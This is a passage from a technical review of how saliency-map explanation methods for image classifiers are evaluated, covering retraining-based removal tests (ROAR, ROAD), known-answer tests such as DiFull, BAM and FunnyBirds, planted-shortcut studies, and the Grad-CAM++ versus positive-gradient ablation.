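Hooker and colleagues' test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), deals with unfamiliar images by training a new network on them. The experimenter first uses an ordinary trained network to compute a map for every training and test image, then replaces the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. They train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. They then repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. If a map finds the informative pixels, accuracy should drop sharply.

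The test used ImageNet and collections of food and bird photographs. One control removed pixels at random, and the other removed them in the order given by an edge detector. The table shows the new networks' percentage accuracy after 90% of the pixels were removed.

| Order of removal | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
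| Edge detector | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |

All three saliency methods did worse than random removal, because the new networks learned more from the pixels these methods left than from those left by random removal. Hooker and colleagues write that this was true at every level of removal, but their full results contain small exceptions. With 10% of the pixels removed, Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets.

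The result also depends on how the pixels are ranked. These figures rank them by signed score, which puts pixels with strongly negative scores at the bottom. When the team squared the scores, so that only their size mattered, all three methods did slightly better than random removal. Some versions that average many noisy maps, including a squared form of SmoothGrad, did far better. So it is safer to conclude that these methods failed when pixels were ranked by signed score than that their maps contain no useful information.

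The main practical obstacle is the amount of training required. Hooker and colleagues made 540 damaged datasets, half of them for a variant that keeps the most important pixels instead of removing them. They trained five networks on each dataset, or 2,700 in total. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used a smaller design with eight methods, five levels of removal and three repetitions. This still required 120 training runs, too many to do on ImageNet, so the paper limited the test to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images.

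### A new network answers a different question

Retraining also changes what the test measures. The maps explain the original network, but the accuracy is measured on new networks that may have learned to use different evidence. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this point, describing ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

For the X-ray classifier that relied on a letter in the corner of the image, a faithful map highlights the letter. ROAR removes the letter from every X-ray and trains a new network, which may learn to recognise the disease from the lungs and do just as well. The map would then get a poor ROAR score, even though it correctly showed what the original network relied on.

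Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant information can hide the effect of removing pixels. They argue that ROAR is still informative when accuracy drops, because the removed pixels were then very likely informative to the original network too. This is plausible, but it means that a bad result for the method, where accuracy barely changes, is much harder to interpret than a good one.

The artificial data they used to justify retraining shows the same problem. Only four of each example's 16 inputs carried information about the label. When they removed the other 12 first, which is the worst possible ranking, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, but the accuracy of retrained models didn't fall until those 12 were gone. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly given a good score to that ranking.

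But all 16 inputs also shared a source of random noise. A linear model fitted to this data will normally use the 12 uninformative inputs to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four, so removing them takes away something the original model relied on. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative inputs. Both results are correct, but only the first measures what the original model relies on, since the second measures how much information the remaining inputs contain.

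### When the holes reveal the answer

Retraining has another side effect, because the new network can learn from the shape or position of the holes. Suppose a network is trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, and the experimenter removes it. The hole is now where the object was, so the new network can still classify every picture correctly, and the test makes an accurate map look worthless.

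Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe the leak using mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing tells us about another. If C is the class, x′ the damaged image and M the mask showing which pixels are gone, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class that a new network could learn from the damaged image, which largely determines its accuracy. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give someone who already knows the mask, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The last is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the damaged image. If all the holes are the same flat colour, anyone can read the mask from the image, so the last term is zero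 and nothing offsets the information leaked by the mask.

To measure the leak, the team trained a network only on masks from CIFAR-10, without any pixel colours. With masks from an averaged version of Integrated Gradients, the network identified the correct class almost 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. The masks alone could therefore account for most of the accuracy in a ROAR test, which may help explain why methods that outline objects do worse than random removal.

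Their solution, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all of their values together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.

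The team argues that retraining is no longer necessary because the filled images look less strange. To support this, they compare how eight methods rank under different versions of the test. The table shows the rank correlations for CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs of Food-101. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, flat colour | CIFAR-10, blended | Food-101, flat colour | Food-101, blended |
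|---|---|---|---|---|
| With and without retraining, most important pixels removed first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, least important removed first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Most and least important removed first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Most and least important removed first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |

The top two rows are good evidence that blending the holes makes retraining less important. The last row is less encouraging, because the agreement between the two removal orders disappeared on Food-101 when ROAD was used as intended, without retraining. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were very close there, so small differences could change the ranking. They also note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method can be good at finding unimportant pixels and bad at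 finding important ones. Even so, an author who uses ROAD should report both orders.

Blending makes the images less strange but doesn't eliminate the problem. For the averaged version of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, when the top 10% of pixels were replaced with a flat colour, the original network's accuracy was 44% and a retrained network's was 75%. With blending, the figures were 68% and 70%. But when half the pixels were missing, they were 46% and 68% even with blending. ROAD is therefore most convincing when only a small part of the image is missing.

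Blurring the highlighted pixels may also leave some of the evidence in place, since classifiers can often recognise a small blurred region from its surroundings. That would make an important region look less important than it is.

Rong and colleagues timed the tests for one saliency method on CIFAR-10, using a single graphics card:

| Test | Network being tested | Time | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
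| Removal with a flat colour | Original | 18 seconds | How does this network respond when the pixels turn this colour? |
| ROAD | Original | 33 seconds | How does this network respond when the pixels blend into their surroundings? |
| ROAR | New ones trained on damaged images | 65 minutes | How much can a new network still learn about the class? |

ROAD is more relevant than ROAR for explaining one particular network, and it takes less than 1% as long. ROAR is better for finding which parts of the images contain information about the class.

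### Both repairs favour smooth maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random removal on photographs of birds. One removed scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle of the same total area, and neither used the network. With 90% of the area gone, retrained networks were still 62% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 5% accurate when they formed a rectangle. Removing scattered pixels leaves neighbouring pixels that contain much of the same information, while a large rectangle can remove the whole bird.

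This suggests that smoothing a map could by itself improve its ROAR score. For example, in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better under ROAR than the paper's proposed method, but smoothing that method's maps brought it level with them.

Song and colleagues tested this more widely, on three datasets with nine kinds of map, including random and edge-detector controls. Blurring the maps improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Some of the differences were small, and the comparisons weren't independent.

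Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. The team proves that a processing step can improve the ROAR result while destroying all of that information. Suppose each image has two pixels, and the label is always the colour of the first one. A saliency method highlights the first pixel for some networks and the second for others. If a program changes every map to highlight the first pixel, ROAR will always remove the pixel that determines the label and give the best possible result. But the maps will then be the same for every network, so they will contain no information about how any particular network works.

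Blurring can still improve a map legitimately, since averaging nearby scores in a noisy map can make the information it already contains easier to use. That justification is harder to apply to the random rectangles, and their result shows that scattered random pixels are a weak control for a method that produces large blobs. A better control would remove a randomly placed blob of the same size and shape.

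### What the order leaves out

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) turns ROAD into a single score. The method removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and averages the difference in predicted probability between the two orders. Three uninformative maps scored low on this measure, although two nearly constant ones can do well on another popular score, Average Drop.

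They also point out that ROAD uses only the order of the pixels. Three regions with scores of 100, 2 and 1 get the same result as regions with scores of 3, 2 and 1. Deletion, insertion and ROAR also use only the order. An author who claims that one region contributed 50 times as much as another therefore needs a test that compares the sizes of the scores with the sizes of the regions' effects on the prediction.

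### Methods that search for the best score

Some newer methods look directly for an order of regions that would do well on these tests. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, divide the image into regions and rate a set of regions X by

F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U∖X)

Here G is the model's response when only the given regions are visible, and U is the set of all regions. The rating is high if X produces a strong response by itself and the response falls when X is hidden. Insertion and deletion measure nearly the same thing.

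A greedy search tries every remaining region at each step and keeps the one that raises F the most. With 100 regions, it needs 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 trials. PhaseWin discards unpromising regions early, so the number of trials grows roughly in proportion to the number of regions, and its results stay close to the greedy search's.

If a method searches for a pixel order that does well on something close to the insertion or deletion test, a good score on that test is weak evidence that the method is generally more faithful than its rivals. The score does show that the search worked, which may be enough for a user who wants to know which regions this model responds to when the others are hidden in a particular way. To support a broader claim, the author should test the order with a replacement value that the search did not use, or use images in which the evidence available to the model is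 known in advance.

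## Does the method find the cause when the cause is known?

A known-answer test fixes in advance which pixels a correct map should mark. The experimenter builds the images, the network or both so that only certain pixels can affect the prediction, then checks that the network uses those pixels, usually by changing them and watching the output. The experimenter scores the map only after this check. The score is often the share of the map inside a region, as in a localisation test, but the region depends on what the network uses rather than on where a person sees the object.

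### Tiles that cannot affect the score

The Grid Pointing Game, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2021, joins photographs of different classes into a grid, typically 2 by 2, and tests the explanation method's map for one of those classes. The score is the share of the map's positive total that falls in that class's tile, which is the energy score from the localisation tests with a tile in place of the box. A map that gives every pixel the same positive value scores 0.25 on a 2 by 2 grid. The test uses only photographs that the network classifies with very high confidence, so each tile should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

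That assumption can fail. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with two breeds of dog in which one dog affects the class score of the other. A map that highlights both dogs may be right, but it gets a lower score in the Grid Pointing Game.

Their test, DiFull, removes the doubt by rewiring the network. Each tile passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the final classification layers. The class score for the top-left tile can then depend only on pixels in that tile, so any importance assigned elsewhere is wrong. The bottom-right tile holds another photograph of the same class, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class. A milder version, DiPart, gives each tile its own final layers but runs the convolutional layers over the whole grid, so pixels in a neighbouring tile can still have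 some influence. The two versions gave very similar results.

The team scored 2,000 maps per method on each test, using two ImageNet networks.

| Method | Importance on disconnected tiles | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation | Almost none | The gradient there is zero |
| Occlusion | Almost none | Covering those tiles changes nothing |
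| Layer-CAM | Almost none | Each cell keeps its own gradient |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | Yes, on the second photograph of the class | One weight applies to the whole grid |
| RISE | Yes, with noisy maps for about half the grids | Random masks reveal several tiles at once |

Grad-CAM can highlight the disconnected tile because it averages gradients across tiles. Suppose a visual pattern has a strength of 1 in both the connected and the disconnected tile, and the class score is twice its strength in the connected one. The gradients are 2 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 1 and multiplies both strengths by that average, so each tile gets 1. Layer-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, multiplies each strength by its own gradient and gets 2 and 0.

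This error affects networks whose final layers treat positions differently. In many networks, though, the layer that Grad-CAM uses feeds directly into an average over all positions, so the gradient is the same at every position and averaging it loses nothing.

RISE fails partly because its formula gives a pixel with no influence a score above zero, equal to the average output over all masks. It would therefore lose points here even with unlimited masks, unless someone subtracted that average first.

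The ranking was almost reversed on the ordinary Grid Pointing Game. Pixel-level gradient maps put positive scores outside the right tile nearly as often as inside it. Grad-CAM did well, but it explained only the last layers, which is an easier task.

Guided Backpropagation passes DiFull even though its maps for ordinary photographs barely change when the weights are random. Both results make sense if the method draws edges wherever the network is connected to the image. An edge drawing of the correct tile, with the other three left blank, would get a perfect score. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) call a high DiFull score necessary but not sufficient, because the test doesn't measure whether the scores inside the tile are right.

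They also found that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes, but that it can give high scores to pixels with no influence if the network is rewritten in an equivalent form. So a pass may hold only for one way of writing the network.

Because the right answer is always in the same place in the grids, Rao and colleagues could also sort each method's maps from best to worst and show the average map for each band, such as the top 2% and the bottom 2%. This lets readers see typical and failed maps that nobody hand-picked.

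### Adding and removing parts of a scene

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The resulting collection, BAM, has 100,000 images and includes every pairing of object and scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, tasks on which guessing would be right 10% of the time. They then removed each part in turn to check what the networks used.

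| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The object is essential to the first network and useless to the second, so a good method should give the object's pixels much higher scores for the first. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference among the saliency methods.

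Yang and Kim also varied the object's importance gradually. They trained ten scene networks, adding a dog to every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. When only bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every class contained them, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's score for the dog closely followed the decline in the dog's importance, while Guided Backpropagation kept drawing the dog's outline and its score hardly changed.

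In a third experiment, they adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed any class score. For over 80% of the images, most methods gave the region much more importance once the dog was there. Only the plain gradient and Grad-CAM mostly did not.

That result is less clear than it looks, because the team kept only the positive scores in each map. If some of the dog's pixels together raise a class score by 5 and others lower it by 5, the dog has no overall effect, but a correct map would still show strong positive scores. The experiment is good evidence that such a picture would mislead a user, but weaker evidence that the signed scores were wrong.

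*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a finer test built from computer-drawn birds. Each of its 50 species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, out of 2,592 possible. Because software draws the scene, it can leave out a part and show what was behind it, which avoids the black patches of a deletion test.

A bird without a beak would still be unfamiliar to a network trained only on complete birds. The team therefore removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images and counted every species that matched the remaining parts as correct. This solves the out-of-distribution problem, but only for networks trained this way.

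A part's true importance is how much the class score drops when that part is removed. The team adds up the map's scores within each part and computes the rank correlation between these totals and the true drops. They rescale the result so that 0.5 means no correlation. The table shows their figures converted back to ordinary correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
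|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The 0.58 is the highest result for any combination of method and network that the experimenters tested. The methods were much better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. When the experimenters kept only the parts that Integrated Gradients marked as important, VGG16's prediction stayed the same for 92% of the birds.

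These low correlations may be partly due to how true importance is defined. Suppose a network gives a species a score of 10 if the image shows the right beak or the right tail, and 0 if it shows neither. When both are present, removing either one alone doesn't change the score, so both have a true importance of zero by this definition, and a map that credits them both counts as wrong. Such overlaps are likely in FunnyBirds because fewer than five parts are often enough to tell 50 species apart. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition treats the parts as if the network processed each one separately, which real networks need not do. They suggest that a simple map of importance may be too crude a summary of the network.

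A control map with the same score everywhere would also help here, but the study's 24 combinations don't include one. Such a map would rank the parts by size, because larger parts collect more of the total score. If larger parts also tend to matter more, the map would get a positive correlation without using any information about the network.

### Shortcuts planted in the training data

A developer often wants to know whether a classifier has learned a shortcut, like the letter in the corner of the X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs to test whether explanations would reveal them. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight background blur to every training image of one class.

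They then checked that the network had learned the shortcut by adding the mark to images that the network had placed in other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the marked class. They treated a network as relying on the shortcut if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every mark and class.

When the shortcut was a visible mark, the maps highlighted it in images that contained it, but they also tended to do so for normal networks. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between each method's maps for tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag.

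| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A detector has to give different results for networks that rely on the tag and normal networks. Guided Backpropagation scores highest on the networks that rely on the tag, and an author who reported only those scores could call it the best detector. On the dog photographs, however, the differences between the two kinds of network are small for every method, and for the gradient, the normal network's maps look slightly more like the ideal.

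SSIM probably inflates all these figures. Most of the ideal map is blank, and two blank windows count as identical, so a mostly blank map can score fairly well without marking the tag.

The blurred background was harder to detect, and none of the saliency methods reliably showed that a network depended on it, even when the experimenters knew what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues had earlier found the same for marks that are hard to see.

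Someone who doesn't know about the shortcut may be looking only at images without it. A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, so any warning would have to be something odd elsewhere in the map. The team looked for this by comparing maps from the two kinds of network on untagged hand X-rays. The maps had an SSIM of 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. The team concluded that the methods give no useful warning.

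By the paper's own rule of thumb, however, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so three of the methods produced different maps for the normal network and the one with the shortcut. This would rarely help a developer, who has one network and no normal copy to compare it with. It is also hard to tell how much of the difference the shortcut causes without knowing how much the maps of two separately trained normal networks differ.

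The same team then tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some were warned about possible shortcuts. Some saw only the predictions, while others also saw one of three explanations: SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. The table shows the median ratings.

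| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Normal, warned | Shortcut, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who used TCAV and had been warned clearly rejected the faulty classifier. The maps seem to have made people less confident in it without convincing them to reject it. SmoothGrad users rated it one point below the normal classifier, with or without a warning, while people who saw only predictions and had no warning rated both 4. A team that followed a rating of 3, the middle of the scale, might well release the faulty classifier anyway.

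A more hopeful reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. The two papers agree that earlier demonstrations were too easy because the people looking at the maps already knew the shortcut.

### Should the data or the model define the right answer?

Many tests on synthetic data can penalize a faithful map because they assume that the right answer is whatever determined the label. If the label is "square", a good map is expected to highlight the square, but a trained network may have found another way to get the label right.

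Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid this by building some of the networks by hand. Because different networks can fit the same data equally well, they argue that only known weights guarantee that the expected answer matches what the network does. They compare their tests to software unit tests, each of which checks one small behaviour. The hand-built networks take tables of numbers rather than images. In one, a second input can cancel the effect of the first.

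Gradient methods do badly on this cancelling network because the cancellation pushes the gradients to zero, so the methods give no importance to either of the two inputs. Integrated Gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but only 0.060 on a trained one, perhaps because a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons. A method can therefore do worse on a hand-built network than on the networks people use.

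The tests also revealed a software fault. DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, had an average error of 62.9 on a network where it should have had none. The cause was a normalisation step that Captum, a popular software library, applied in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. Authors of new methods can use such tests to check whether their code implements the formula correctly before testing whether the formula is any good.

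Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks to recognise images of shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, 95% of the Integrated Gradients map fell on the shape for a convolutional network, but only 68% for a vision transformer. They suggest that the transformer may draw on patches from all over the image. The lower figure is an error of the method unless the transformer does work this way. Their hand-built networks remove this ambiguity, but it returns with trained networks.

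Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, still use trained networks but take the right answer from the network's own behaviour. Like Hesse and colleagues, they remove a component S and define its importance as f(x) − f(x∖S), where f is the model's output and x∖S is the input without S. They argue that an explanation should describe how the model reaches its prediction, even when the model relies on something undesirable. For the X-ray classifier, the right answer is then the letter in the corner, whereas a definition based on the data would give the lungs. Their approach also works for inaccurate networks, because the experimenter measures each component's effect instead of assuming it.

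One test compared six methods on black and white silhouettes of the FunnyBirds. On a measure of how much the map overlaps with the true importances, where 1 is perfect, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scored highest, at 0.38, and LIME lowest, at 0.29. On a measure of how well the map separates relevant from irrelevant pixels, LIME scored highest, at 0.93, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.51, about the same as a random map. LIME probably did well on the second measure because it first divides the image into segments, which separates the bird from the empty background. It can therefore score well without identifying which part of the bird mattered.

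The scores behind these averages also vary widely between images. Integrated Gradients has an average overlap of 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.43, which is close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. Most images must therefore have scored near 0 or 1 rather than near the average.

Even when the right answer is computed from the model itself, the tester has to choose how to change the input. In their test on tables of numbers, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lowered each input by one step of 0.01 and recorded the change in output. The gradient scored an almost perfect 0.98 for overlap, compared with 0.64 for Integrated Gradients, but this test favors the gradient because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change. Setting inputs to zero instead can reverse the ranking, as it did for the model f = 3a + b. Lee and colleagues mostly set inputs to zero, so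 their right answers depend on that replacement value. A known-answer test has a single right answer only once the author has defined "importance", and the definition should match what the method is meant to measure.

### From built images to photographs

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. This is convincing when the built task contains the same difficulty as real tasks in a simpler form. If a method highlights a pasted dog equally for a network that relies on it and a network that doesn't, it is unlikely to do better on natural photographs. The argument is weaker when the built task adds a difficulty that real tasks lack. For example, Grad-CAM's failure on DiFull depends on final layers that read only one tile, and a network that averages over all positions has no such layers.

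A method's success on BAM is harder to generalize to ordinary photographs than its failure. In BAM, the object and the scene are independent by design, and each network needs only one of them. In photographs of huskies, fur, ears, a harness and snow often occur together, and a classifier may use a little of each, so removing any one of them may change the prediction very little.

Hesse and colleagues accept that their birds don't represent all the challenges of natural images, and they recommend also testing on real photographs. When they added realistic backgrounds and textured parts, the results barely changed because the networks learned to ignore these additions. This gives some reassurance about visual clutter, but little about photographs where the background is useful evidence, as snow is for recognizing huskies.

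A network may also solve the built task in an unplanned way. The objects in BAM have cut-out borders, and a network could learn to rely on them. Removing the whole object also removes its border, so the accuracy check would give the same result whether the network used the border or the rest of the object. The score should therefore be no more detailed than the check. BAM meets this requirement by averaging the map over the whole object, but it should not be used to decide whether the dog's outline or its fur deserved more importance.

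The planted-tag test has a similar gap. If adding the tag switches the prediction, the tag is enough to change it, but the network may still use the rest of the hand, which the ideal map leaves unmarked. Checking this would require keeping the tag and changing the hand. The 85% threshold also allows up to 15% of the images to keep their original prediction, and a map that marks only the tag may be wrong for those images.

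Checking whether the known cause affects the prediction on each image avoids much of this problem. In one of the FunnyBirds tests, Hesse and colleagues score a map only if removing the relevant parts from that bird has the expected effect on the network. A researcher who plants a tag can likewise erase it from each test image and score only the maps for images where the prediction changes. The same check works on an X-ray that already has a letter in the corner, if the researcher can remove the letter without leaving a visible patch.

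## Which part of the method does the work?

A method may beat its rivals on a test for reasons other than its main idea, because authors rarely change one thing at a time. A new weighting formula may come with a finer grid, a blur and a hundred extra runs of the network, and the score reflects their combined effect. An ablation separates these effects by removing or replacing one component while keeping the rest the same.

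| What else may have changed | Why it can raise the score | Ablation that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Explaining only the last few layers is an easier task | Compute every method's map at the same layer |
| Resolution | Large cells hide stray pixels; small cells fit small objects | Average the finer map over the coarser map's cells |
| Smoothing | Several tests favour smooth maps | Apply the same blur to every method |
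| Negative values | Many scores count only positive values | Drop the negative values in the older method too |
| Number of model runs | Averaging more runs reduces noise | Give every method the same number of runs |
| Settings | The author tuned the new method and left its rivals at their defaults | Tune every method on the same separate images, with the same number of tries |

A method that raises a map's resolution can also change other things that affect its score. The last layers of common networks give maps of only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells. Earlier layers can give maps of 56 by 56 cells, but these are noisier. Domeniconi and colleagues propose RefineCAM, which multiplies the fine map by the coarse one to remove the noise and works with any method of the Grad-CAM family. They report that it consistently beats existing methods on their own combined score, part of which rewards maps with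 a low total. But multiplying two maps with values between 0 and 1 can't raise any value, so the total will often fall even if the coarse map is useless. Multiplying the fine map by the coarse map of an unrelated photograph would show how much of the gain comes from the lower total.

### Grad-CAM++ and positive gradients

Grad-CAM weights each of a layer's grids by its average gradient. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, object that this gives a small weight to a pattern that covers few cells. If a photograph contains several dogs in different poses, some of them may fade from the map. Their example has three grids of 80 cells, with 15, 4 and 2 active cells. If every active cell has a gradient of 1, the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, although all three patterns belong to the object.

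They solve this by weighting the individual cells. In the formulas below, wₖ is the weight of grid k, g is the gradient of the class score at one cell, Z is the number of cells, T is the grid's total activation, and the sums run over the cells.

Grad-CAM: wₖ = (1/Z) Σ g

Grad-CAM with positive gradients: wₖ = (1/Z) Σ max(0, g)

Grad-CAM++: wₖ = Σ α max(0, g), where α = g² / (2g² + T g³)

Grad-CAM++ also applies an exponential to the class score, but this multiplies every weight by the same number, which has no effect once the software rescales the map.

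Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, argue that the elaborate cell weights do almost nothing. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by g² gives

α = 1 / (2 + T g)

If T g is small compared with 2, α is about ½ for every cell. The Grad-CAM++ weight is then ½ Σ max(0, g), which is the positive-gradient weight multiplied by Z/2. That factor is the same for every grid, so it also cancels when the software rescales the map.

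To check whether T g is small, they ran VGG16 on 10,000 photographs and found that α clustered around ½. For one sample image, most values of T g lay between −0.2 and 0.15.

In the example with three grids, gradients of 1 and activations of 1 give α values of 1/17, 1/6 and 1/4. The grids then get weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, which are much more even than 15, 4 and 2. With gradients of 0.01, the weights are 0.070, 0.020 and 0.010, close to the original proportions. The formula therefore achieves its original aim of evening out the patterns only when T g is large, and T g was usually small in the network that Lerma and Lucas examined.

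Lerma and Lucas also criticize the derivation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues obtain α by requiring the weights to reproduce the class score. This gives one equation per class but a separate unknown for every cell of every grid, so there are infinitely many solutions. They then differentiate both sides as if α were constant. Lerma and Lucas point out that the same procedure applied to αx = x² would give α = 2x, when the correct answer is α = x.

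A badly derived formula can still work, so they tested whether this one does. They multiplied each photograph by its map, ran the network on the result and compared the probability of the correct class under two methods. The table gives the average ratio of the two probabilities for 4,219 photographs that the network had classified correctly with more than 50% confidence. A ratio above 1 favours the method named first.

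| Comparison | Maps from class-score gradients | Maps from probability gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Positive gradients against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against positive gradients | 1.06 | 1.01 |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, positive gradients alone provide about 70% of the gain in the left column and 93% in the right. "Equivalent" is therefore fair for the right column but too strong for the left. The remaining 6% is small, but with this many photographs it is unlikely to be due to chance. The test covers only one network, but most of the improvement came from a change that takes one line of code.

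Chattopadhyay and colleagues came close to finding this themselves. They measured the average drop, which is the percentage fall in the network's confidence when it receives the photograph multiplied by the map. Lower is better. Their results for VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2007 fill three cells of a two-by-two table:

| | All gradients | Positive gradients only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cell weights | 28.54 (Grad-CAM) | Not tested |
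| Elaborate cell weights | 32.43 | 19.53 (Grad-CAM++) |

They ran the version in the bottom left to justify discarding negative gradients, and it supports that choice. But it also means that the elaborate weights made Grad-CAM worse when negative gradients were kept. The missing ablation is Grad-CAM with only positive gradients. A result near 19.5 would have meant that the elaborate weights added nothing, while a result near 28.5 would have meant that neither change worked without the other.

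The bottom-left version isn't a clean test of the weights either. Lerma and Lucas found values of α as extreme as −1,398,101, which occur when T g is close to −2. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so T g can be close to −2 only when the gradient is negative. Grad-CAM++ discards cells with negative gradients, so these extreme values never reach its maps. The bottom-left version keeps all the gradients and therefore includes the extreme values, which may be why it did worse than Grad-CAM.

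The gain might also come from map size, because a map that leaves more of the photograph visible usually causes a smaller drop. Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran the right ablation to test this, keeping the same share of pixels from both methods' maps. Grad-CAM++ did at least as well as Grad-CAM at every share they tried.

Researchers who compare a new method with Grad-CAM should check which formula their software uses. Lerma and Lucas found implementations that already restrict Grad-CAM to positive gradients but still call it Grad-CAM.

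### The same layer and the same blur

Grad-CAM usually explains only the last layers of a network, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients explain the whole network. A table comparing these methods therefore also compares layers. Rao and colleagues remove this difference with a procedure they call ML-Att. They treat everything before a chosen layer as preprocessing and apply every method to that layer's activations as the input.

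Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients do poorly on the Grid Pointing Game when applied to the input pixels, but they did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the final convolutional layer. Grad-CAM did poorly when applied to the earliest layers. On VGG11, it typically put less of its map in the correct tile than a uniform map would. In their later paper, Rao and colleagues found the same trends in seven networks.

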